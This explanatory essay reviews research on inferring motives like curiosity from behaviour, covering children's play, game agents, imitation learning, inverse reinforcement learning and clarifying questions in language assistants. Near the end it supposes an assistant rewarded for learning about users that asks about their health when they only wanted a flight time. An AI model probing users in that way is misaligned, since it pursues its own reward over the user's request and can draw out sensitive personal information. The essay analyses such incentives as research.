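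For 16 children, the experimenter and the child pressed both levers together three times, and both figures rose each time. This evidence was confounded, meaning it could not separate the two levers' effects. The other children also saw someone press each lever alone. The experimenter then put the red box beside a new yellow box with one lever, told each child to go ahead and play, and left for a minute.

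Children who had seen confounded evidence played longer with the red box than with the new one. Children in two of the three comparison groups played longer with the new box, and those in the third divided their time about equally. Every child had the same two boxes, with the same mechanisms inside, so a fixed reward on the state of the boxes predicts no difference between the groups. An observer who watched only that minute of play might conclude that the groups simply liked different toys.

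The children's uncertainty does predict a difference in play. Each figure might respond to the left lever, to the right lever, to either, or only to both together. That gives 4 × 4 = 16 possible mechanisms, or 4 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. Under all 16, both figures rise when someone presses both levers, so the three joint presses rule out none of them. Pressing one lever alone leaves four possibilities, and then pressing the other alone leaves one. A child rewarded for information could therefore have gained 4 bits from the red box after confounded evidence, but none after the other demonstrations.

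Familiarity is a weaker explanation, because the groups had watched the figures for similar lengths of time (11.6 to 13.5 seconds on average) and a preference for new objects would favour the yellow box in every group. A bonus for rarely seen events could still explain the difference if it counted "left lever alone" as a separate event, because only the children with confounded evidence had never seen it. The bonus would have to count what the child had watched as well as what she had done, because in one comparison group only the experimenter pressed the levers separately, and those children still played less with the red box than the children with confounded evidence.

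The experiment also doesn't fully rule out a state-based reward for an agent that sees only part of the world. A child who likes the duck may want to know which lever raises it. But she had little need to find out, because she could reach both levers at once and knew that pressing them together worked.

How long the children played is better evidence of their motives than what they did with the levers. Of the 16 children who saw confounded evidence, 12 pressed each lever separately, which reveals how the box works. But between 31% and 50% of the children in the other groups did so too, even though they had already seen the answer and spent less time with the box. Children probably made some of these presses just to see the duck again. Schulz and Bonawitz did not test whether the children learned the mechanism, and most of the children were visitors to a science museum, who may be unusually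 keen to explore.

Other experiments suggest that predicting a child's play requires knowing what she believes as well as what she has seen. Van Schijndel and Raijmakers (2010), in *How is children's exploratory play influenced by evidence conflicting with their theory?*, describe a study in which six- and seven-year-olds were more likely to play with a balance toy after seeing it contradict their theory of balance. A child who thinks everything balances at its middle will be surprised by a lopsided block that balances near its heavy end, while a child who takes weight into account will not.

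How children explore also depends on their beliefs about other people. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, found that when an adult deliberately taught preschoolers one function of a toy, they played almost exclusively with that function. Children who saw an adult produce the same effect without seeming to know the toy explored it more broadly. One plausible reason is that children expect a teacher to show them everything worth knowing. If so, whether children believe there is more to find after the same demonstration depends on whether they think the adult is teaching them.

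### Scoring players on candidate motives

In these experiments, the researchers controlled what the children knew. Researchers have instead used recordings of video game play to calculate how much novelty, information or control each player obtained, and examined which of these is associated with playing like a person or playing well.

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, applied such measures to artificial agents and compared the agents with people. They recorded up to seven agents in three Atari games and a wood-collecting task in Minecraft, for a total of over 2 billion steps. Some agents learned from the game's score, some from a reward for novelty or surprise, and some from both. One agent pressed buttons at random and another did nothing. They shrank each screen to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness to count how often it occurred. They measured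 an agent's similarity to human players as the number of distinct screens that both encountered, divided by the number that either encountered.

Input entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its time over different screens, had the highest correlation with human similarity. Matusch and colleagues concluded that intrinsic rewards may capture more of human behaviour than typical task rewards do. However, the correlations depend heavily on the agent that did nothing, which scored at or near zero on almost everything:

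| Measure | Correlation with human similarity, all agents | The same, without the idle agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | About 0.3 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | About 0.2 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | About 0.6 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | About −0.2 |

The last column is calculated from the values in the paper's appendix, with scores standardised within each game. The appendix gives the Minecraft similarities to only one significant digit, but task reward also comes first when only the Atari games are included. Much of the published pattern therefore reflects the difference between a person and an agent that does nothing, so it is weak evidence about which motive best describes human players.

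An agent that sees more distinct screens has more chances to see one that a person saw, and this alone links the similarity measure to entropy. Even the most similar agents shared only 3.5% of their screens with people. Matusch and colleagues also didn't know what instructions the human players had received, so those players may have been trying to win rather than to explore. The measures did not carry over well between games either. In Minecraft, the random agent scored highest on both entropy and information gain, probably because swinging the camera around produces many different images.

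Lidayan and colleagues recorded 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over playing Crafter, a simpler game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes with no assigned goal. Players can gather materials, build tools, eat, sleep and fight, but the researchers explained only the controls and showed no score. They measured how much of the game each player discovered, for example by counting achievements such as making a pickaxe.

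Players who discovered more also had higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety (entropy) may be the more useful signal early in exploration and control (empowerment) later.

How they calculated the measures may account for part of this result. Their description of the game's state includes what the player is carrying, so making a new tool creates new states and tends to raise entropy. They add up empowerment over all the states a player has experienced, which favours players who reach more of them. Information gain depends on how often a player has tried an action in a given state. The first try counts for 0.69 and the tenth for 0.10, whether or not the action does anything. They average information gain over everything a player does in one life, so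 it falls as actions repeat and may penalise players who survive longer.

The artificial agents in the same study provide a check on inferring motives from scores, because their rewards are known. An agent rewarded for achievements and health reached about the same entropy and empowerment as one rewarded for novelty, and an agent rewarded for entropy reached less entropy than either. An observer who took each agent's highest score as its motive would have been wrong about some of them. Human players' scores also measure what their play produced, which may differ from what they wanted. Brändle and colleagues' analysis of Little Alchemy came closer to motives because it examined players' individual choices instead of their totals.

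Some players in Crafter talked to themselves, which gave better evidence of their aims than their scores did. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often also unlocked more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8. The share of questions showed no such relation. Ten children are too few to establish much, but the recordings include an example of a motive that would be hard to infer from play alone. One player proposed to "figure out what happens when i die", and a deliberate death looks like bad play in a record of states and actions.

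### Copying play without naming a motive

An engineer who wants a robot to open drawers may not need to know why people play with drawers. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) had people steer a simulated robot arm, with no assigned task, at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. In one sequence, an operator picks up the block, pushes it around, uses it to slide the door, drops it in the cabinet and then drops it off the table.

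Instead of asking what the operator wanted, Lynch and colleagues turned the recording into training examples:

1. Cut out a short window, about a second long, at a random place.
2. Treat the situation at the end of the window as the goal.
3. Train a neural network to reproduce the operator's actions, given the current situation and that goal.

Two windows can start and end alike but contain different actions. A person can place a ball in a cup, toss it in or bounce it in, and an average of the three might miss the cup. Lynch and colleagues therefore added a plan z, a list of numbers that stands for one way of reaching the goal. Training minimises

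−(1 ÷ κ) Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g, z) + β KL(q(z | window) ‖ p(z | s, g))

Here κ is the length of the window, and π is the probability that the network gives to the operator's action aₜ in situation sₜ with goal g. One part of the network, q, infers the plan from the whole window. Another, p, proposes plans from only the start s and the goal. The KL term, weighted by β, penalises the difference between q and p, so that p learns to propose plans that people used. After training, p proposes a plan for whatever goal the user supplies.

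One network trained on play succeeded 85.5% of the time on 18 tasks, such as opening the drawer or pushing a particular button. Eighteen specialist networks, each trained on 100 demonstrations of its own task, averaged 70.3%. Both figures come from tests that gave the networks the objects' exact positions. In equal recording time, play covered 4.2 times as many arrangements of the objects as the demonstrations did. Play also included fumbles and recoveries, which may be why the network trained on it would try again after a failure. In one test, it closed the sliding door on its third attempt.

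The network learned from the operator how to reach a chosen situation, though Lynch and colleagues tested this only at the same desk and left new objects and rooms to later work. It did not learn how to choose goals, so someone has to supply them. They describe play as starting with an operator who picks a goal out of curiosity or some other motive, but the training treats wherever a window ends as its goal, even if the operator got there by accident. If a child presses one lever to learn what it does and the duck pops up, the same procedure would treat the raised duck as the child's goal. A robot trained on the recording could raise the duck on request, but the recording would give it no reason to test the levers.

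Robotics researchers still build on this work. *DreamFormer* (2026) describes the same difficulty, that several behaviours can link one start to one goal, and *PlayWorld* (2026) uses robots' autonomous play to learn models of how the world responds. Sheng and colleagues, whose method found three reward maps in the mouse recordings, also applied it to recordings of people steering robot arms, which it divided into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. They argue that rewards are more compact than copied skills and transfer better when the world responds differently to the same actions. But these phases are stages of moving an object, and they don't explain why anyone wanted to move it.

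### Copying a search

A policy learned by imitation can also search for things. Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (*Habitat-Web*, 2022) paid people online to steer a virtual robot through scanned homes and find objects such as chairs or plants. They collected 80,000 of these searches and trained a network to predict each action from the camera images so far. The network's memory let it take account of where it had already been. It received no reward for finding the object, covering ground or becoming less uncertain.

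For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on shortest paths generated by a program that knew where the object was. With roughly equal amounts of data, the network trained on human searches found the object in 31.6% of trials in new homes, compared with 4.4% for the network trained on shortest paths. A demonstrator that knows the whole state never needs to look around, so its paths contain no searching to copy. People didn't know where the object was, so they looked at twice as much of the home.

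With 70,000 human searches, the success rate rose to 35.4%, slightly above the 34.6% of the best agent trained by reward in their comparison. That agent's designers had rewarded exploration as well as progress towards the object. In a harder task, where the robot had to find an object and put it somewhere else, Ramrakhya and colleagues tried a reward of this kind themselves. Until the robot saw the object, it earned

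0.25 × 0.995ᵗ ÷ v

where t is the number of steps so far and v is the time already spent in that part of the home. This is a history-based reward, and the agent trained with it, along with rewards for progress, never completed the task. The copying network succeeded in about 17.5% of trials with new starting positions in familiar homes, but in only 8.3% in new homes, where people succeeded in 94.9%.

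The network also picked up habits of searching. It would step into a room and soon turn back, or turn on the spot to look around:

| Behaviour when looking for an object | People | Copy of human searches | Copy of shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peeks into a room and leaves | 13.8% | 19.6% | 3.0% |
| Turns on the spot to look around | 5.1% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Sees at least three quarters of the home | 52.1% | 55.3% | 10.1% |
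| Goes straight to the object at the end | 23.6% | 10.3% | 0% |

The network that copied people looked around about as much as they did, but made less use of what it saw. People found the object in 93.7% of trials, and went straight to it at the end more than twice as often as the network did. The network sometimes failed because it stopped just short of the object, got stuck against obstacles or circled among several objects of the right kind. A policy's resemblance to a human searcher is therefore poor evidence that it searches as well as a person, or for the same reason.

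These searches were instrumental because the workers had an object to find. A planner with a reward for reaching the object would stop peeking into rooms if someone gave it the object's location. The copying network has no such reward, so it would stop only if its training had included similar cases. Its search behavior carried over to new homes because they resembled the recorded ones and looking around was still useful there. To predict whether people would keep looking once the information was no longer useful, an observer would still need to know why they looked.

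## Misread curiosity and the agents trained on it

A woman on her way home turns into a side street, reads a notice in the window of a shop that has not opened yet, and walks on. She wanted to know what sort of shop it would be. An observer whose model has no room for that motive must still account for the detour, and can misread it in four ways:

| Wrong reading | What the observer adds to the model | What it predicts for the next evening |
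|---|---|---|
| She likes the side street | A reward for a place | She takes the side street again |
| She likes reading notices | A reward for an act | She reads the same notice again |
| She made a slip | More noise in her choices | She is as likely to take any other detour of that length |
| She thought the shop was open | A false belief | She walks straight home, and comes back when the shop opens |

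If she walks straight home the next evening, that counts against the first two readings. In the light-dark simulation, the method that ignored beliefs made the first kind of error when it attributed a detour to a liking for a part of the room. The false belief is harder to rule out because it predicts the same behavior the next evening as curiosity does. The observer has to wait until the shop opens to see whether she goes in.

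Treating the detour as a slip distorts the observer's other inferences. Suppose the detour is 3 units worse than the direct route, and she makes one like it every third evening, each time to read something new. The exponential rule fits that rate only if σ is about 4.3. An observer who uses the same σ for her other choices will expect her to choose a dinner that is 3 units better than the alternative only two times in three.

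### How a wrong model changes the inferred reward

An inference method returns the best reward among those it allows, even when none of them is right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists the three models of choice that researchers use most: people act optimally, follow the exponential rule, or maximise causal entropy. Real behaviour is more complex than any of these, so all three are misspecified, meaning that none of them is the true process. According to a summary of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, researchers also typically describe the observed behaviour with a stationary policy. A curious person breaks that assumption whatever her reward is, because she stops at a notice today and passes it tomorrow.

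In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans group the errors by whether the observer is wrong about a person's available actions, her information, or her long-term plans. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted the walk. If she keeps resetting passwords she has forgotten, the observer may infer that resetting passwords is her goal. Even a POMDP has trouble with this case, because its agent never forgets what it has observed.

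Their example about plans is a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model on which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. A score based on probabilities penalizes this model more, but not by much. If the wrong model gives a probability of 0.99 to each of the first 99 days and 0.01 to the last, a model with the right motive must give her actual behaviour an average probability (geometric mean) of at least 94.6% per day to beat it. A small mistake about how she pursues her goal could put the right model below that threshold. Curiosity is even easier to miss, since a person may show it only once in a month of walks, by looking at a notice.

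Steinhardt and Evans point out that short snapshots of many people are much more common than long records of one person. Suppose that every day for a month, a camera records 20 people reading the shop's notice. They could be the same 20 people, who like reading it, or 600 different people who each wanted to know what it said. The daily count is the same in both cases, so only a record that follows individuals can show whether their interest fades.

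One remedy is to consider more candidates. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer preferences, beliefs and biases together. Their agents walk through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Some agents multiply the value of a reward at delay d by 1 ÷ (1 + kd), which makes a nearby temptation hard to resist.

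In one scene, an agent takes the long way to the vegetarian café. It may be avoiding the doughnut shop on the short route because it expects to give in. But the long way also passes the noodle shop, which is closed, so the agent may have wanted noodles and believed the shop was open. The inference links what the agent wanted to what it believed. If the agent was confident that the shop was open, it must have liked noodles a good deal, but if it knew the shop was closed, the walk gives no evidence about whether it likes noodles.

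In another test, an agent eats doughnuts twice and goes to the vegetarian café once. A model without the bias infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The full model gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, and 54% of human judges agreed. The judges' figure has a 7-point margin of error, so it is compatible with an even split.

The utilities in this wider set still depend only on world states and actions, so none of them can represent the motive of someone who took the long way just to find out whether the noodle shop had closed. The observer would have to explain her walk by a taste for noodles, a weakness for doughnuts or a mistake.

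### Three readings of one look

The two boxes make it possible to work out which observations would correct such a mistake. Suppose the player chooses a box today and an attendant opens it a week later, so a look through the pane is the only way to learn anything now. As before, a look is right 80% of the time and costs 1. The observer has seen her look once and considers three explanations:

- She likes looking, and gets 2 for each look whatever it shows. Her net gain is 1.
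- She wants the prize, which is worth 10. Her net gain is 2.
- She wants to know where the prize is, and gets 10 for each nat she learns. Her net gain is 0.93.

All three explain the first look. They make different predictions when the game changes:

| Change to the game | Likes looking | Wants the prize | Wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize is larger, or the pane is clearer | Looks | Looks | Looks |
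| The boxes become transparent | Looks | Does not look | Does not look |
| The boxes are empty, and she knows it | Looks | Does not look | Does not look |
| A worthless button replaces the prize | Looks | Does not look | Looks, if she wonders where the button is |
| She hands in her choice before looking | Looks | Does not look | Looks |
| She may look as often as she likes | Never stops | Stops after one look | Stops when one box leads by two |

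Two of these changes, making the boxes transparent and offering the pane after the player has handed in her choice, are enough to separate the readings. A player who likes looking will use the pane in both cases, and one who wants the prize will use it in neither. A player who wants to know will use it only after handing in her choice.

Emptying the boxes is a poor test of curiosity because it removes both the prize and the uncertainty about where it is. Replacing the prize with a button keeps the uncertainty, but she may not care where a button is, so declining to look wouldn't show that she lacked curiosity about the prize. Having her hand in her choice before she can look avoids both problems, because the prize and the uncertainty remain but she can no longer use what she learns to choose a box.

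An observer can identify a fixed liking for looking from repeated looks, but can tell the other two readings apart only if the observer already knows how much the player values the prize or the knowledge. A curious player who gets 6 per nat instead of 10 stops after one look, just as the prize-seeker does. If the cost of a look falls to 0.5, a far-sighted prize-seeker and a curious player who gets 5 per nat both keep looking until one box leads by two.

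Raising the price of a single look in the original game never separates the readings. If she refuses to pay more than 2, she may place a value of 2 on looking itself, 6.7 on the prize, or 10.4 on each nat of knowledge. But comparing the most she will pay in different games can measure each motive when she has several. Suppose she will pay up to 0.5 for one look when the boxes are transparent, 1.5 when she looks after handing in her choice, and 4.5 in the original game. She then values looking itself at 0.5. The extra 1 in the second game is for 0.193 nats, so she values knowledge at about 5.2 per nat. The extra 3 in the original game is 0.3 times the value of the prize, so she values the prize at 10. These calculations assume that the motives add up.

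The other misreadings need their own checks. If she likes standing beside the boxes, she will stand there even when someone has covered the pane. If she looks in nine rounds out of ten after handing in her choice, she looks too often for the exponential rule to explain it as slips. She might wrongly believe that she can still change her choice, but that belief should fade after a few rounds, while her curiosity should persist because the attendant hides the prize again each time.

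None of the changes in the table can distinguish wanting to know something from silently guessing it and rewarding herself for being right. The earlier construction with guesses was designed to match a reward for knowledge, so the two give the same predictions for every change.

A helper who knows where the prize is should act differently in each case. If she wants the prize, the helper can silently hand in the right box for her. If she wants to know where the prize is, the helper should tell her, because a silent helper would win her the prize but leave her wondering for a week. If she likes looking, the helper should leave the pane uncovered.

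### Choosing the next environment

Several groups have automated the choice of what to observe next. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score each possible set-up ξ by its expected information gain about the reward r:

EIG(ξ) = E[log p(τ | r, ξ) − log p(τ | ξ)]

Here τ is the behaviour the observer would record, and the score measures how much easier that behaviour would be to predict if one knew the reward. Suppose the three readings of the player are equally likely and she makes no errors. Observing another first look in the original game then scores 0 bits. Making the boxes transparent scores 0.92 bits, as does requiring her to hand in her choice. Together, the two tests provide all 1.58 bits needed to distinguish the three readings.

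Bajgar and colleagues tested the score in small grid worlds, where the observer chose the cell from which a simulated expert would start. An older rule picks the start from which the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In one grid, this rule chose a "jail" cell every time. The expert could not leave the jail, so it acted at random there and revealed nothing about the rewards elsewhere. This is the noisy-TV problem, but it affects the observer rather than the agent being observed.

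In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose which environments to collect demonstrations from, where each environment responds differently to the same actions. They aim to infer a reward that still predicts good behaviour when the environment changes. The observer first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then takes each new demonstration from the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

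They prove that after this warm-up, the loss in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

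In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders evenly, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

The simulated experts in these mazes see the whole maze. They have nothing to find out, so no choice of mazes could reveal how much they value knowledge. To measure that, an observer would have to vary what the experts can see and whether they can still use that information. The reward would also have to depend on the experts' beliefs, but Villin and colleagues restrict it to states and actions.

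### Assistants that answer instead of asking

Developers of language assistants also infer a reward from human choices. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developers train the assistant to produce replies that score well. If people judge each reply without the conversation that follows, they compare a clarifying question with an answer before seeing what the question leads to.

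Suppose a user asks how long the flight to Georgia takes, and is equally likely to mean the country or the US state. A right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one earns 0, and an extra exchange deducts 1. Answering immediately earns 5 points on average, while asking which Georgia the user means and then answering correctly earns 9. But someone who scores only the first reply will give the immediate answer an average of 5 and the question −1, because, like the player with a single move left, they see no benefit in gathering information.

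*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of how often assistants ask questions. The researchers took conversations in which a person acted as teacher, emotional supporter or persuader, and had language models write that person's next turn. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements, which people use to establish that they understand each other. The models' turns were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one than the humans' turns. Human supporters asked for clarification in 3.05% of turns, while GPT-3.5 never did when it wrote the supporter's turns.

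The study also traced part of the gap to preference training. In a widely used set of comparisons, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, against 18.35% of the rejected ones. As Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model on these comparisons, its choices about where to ask questions matched people's less and less. Its rate of clarifying questions did not fall, though it was below 1% both before and after training. The comparisons were synthetic, so they are weak evidence about what human raters prefer.

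Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, examined logs of real use of language models. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users asked the models to clarify in 6% of theirs. People playing the assistant in another set of conversations also asked for clarification in 2% of turns, so the models' low rate is weaker evidence of a problem than it may seem. But users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with language models, compared with only 3% with human assistants. This comparison is rough because the tasks also differed.

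The same researchers built a benchmark of 1,740 real requests, some of which call for a question. Models from 2024 and early 2025 behaved correctly in 96% of cases where no question was needed but only 2% of cases where one was. Their overall accuracy averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from chance. The labels are uncertain because they come from a model that forecasts whether the user will run into trouble, and its forecasts were only moderately better than chance.

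### Scoring the reply by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, changed when the scoring takes place. They used real search queries for which different annotators had found different answers, and treated each answer as what one simulated user wanted. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model proposes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
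2. Each simulated user replies to each question.
3. The model answers each user in the light of the reply.
4. Each question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, and the direct answer scores the share who wanted it.

If four users send the same query and two of them want the answer the model would give immediately, answering directly scores 50%. A clarifying question that separates all the meanings can score 100%. A question that doesn't change the model's guess also scores 50%, and the direct answer is preferred in a tie.

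The table compares the resulting models by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well their answers match the ones the users wanted:

| How the model responds | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after training on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, with further training on single-reply scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, with further training on scores for the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

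The last two rows use the same candidate questions and differ only in the scoring, so they are good evidence that single-reply scores undervalue useful questions. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the language model that played the user had seen the right answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that stated it outright, but other replies may have contained hints that a real user could not give. With Llama 2, asking raised F1 even on unambiguous queries, from 25.4 to 38.3.

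Deciding when to ask was harder than deciding what to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so for 56% of queries and reached an F1 of 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the researchers chose the queries at random. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to longer conversations. It simulates up to w further exchanges after each candidate reply, then scores the whole conversation by task success and by how interactive another language model judges it to be, minus a penalty for length. In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply makes several assumptions and supplies faulty code, while another first asks about the user's preferences. The faulty code scored higher on immediate helpfulness. On the full score,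 the question scored slightly higher with no simulated exchanges and much higher when w was 2 or 3.

Because the score rewards interactivity directly, some of the trained model's questions may have little to do with foresight. On document editing, the trained model was rated 92 out of 100 for interactivity, compared with 62 for a model that was only instructed to ask questions. Its similarity to the target document was 36.8, compared with 35.0. But adding look-ahead to the same score components also improved results, which supports the longer horizon. In a study with 201 people, users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original model and finished 10.4% sooner.

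### A longer horizon or a reward for knowing

A developer could instead reward the assistant for learning about the user. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, treat the type of user as the hidden state of a POMDP and add a bonus to the reward for each turn:

γφ(b′) − φ(b)

Here b and b′ are the assistant's beliefs about the user before and after the exchange, and φ is higher for better beliefs. This applies reward shaping to beliefs, and Wan and colleagues cite a proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

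Suppose there are two equally likely types of user, γ is 0.9, and φ is minus the assistant's uncertainty about the user's type, in nats. A question that reveals the type earns a bonus of 0.693 immediately and nothing afterwards. If the assistant never asks, it earns 0.069 every turn, which also adds up to 0.693 after discounting. The bonus therefore gives the assistant no long-run reason to ask. It only moves the credit for a useful question to the moment of asking, where a learning algorithm can find it more easily.

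The cancellation requires that the conversation never end. If it stops after five turns, the assistant that never asked has collected only 0.28, so asking earns 0.41 more. The bonus then becomes a real reward for knowing, unless the designer sets φ to zero when the conversation ends. Leaving out the factor γ has a similar effect even in an endless conversation.

For questions that help with the user's task, the longer horizon is the essential fix because it makes the score reflect the question's purpose. A bonus for knowing can still help with training. Wan and colleagues' method, which uses such a bonus, was better at drawing out simulated users' preferences and adapting to them than training that already scored whole conversations. They argue that a reward at the end of a conversation is too sparse to show which early question helped, and that a model can learn to please only the majority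 of users.

A real reward for knowing would change the assistant's goal. The assistant would favour asking about the user's health over asking which Georgia they meant if the health question removed more uncertainty, even when the user only wanted a flight time. Shaikh and colleagues warn in both papers that more questions may lead people to disclose sensitive information.

The tests from the two boxes also apply to assistants, since asking a question whose answer is already clear from the conversation is like looking into a transparent box. In a test on reading passages, which its training had not covered, Wu and colleagues' model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions and 28% of clear ones. Before that training, it had asked on 16% and 10%. Training made it more likely to ask in both cases, which is partly what one would expect from a reward for the act of asking. Some people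 in the user study complained that it asked for information they had already given.

Some questions, such as what the boiling point of water is at sea level, should get the same answer whatever the user says next. An assistant trained only for the user's eventual success has no reason to ask who the user is, but an assistant rewarded for learning about its users, even when this doesn't help them, does.
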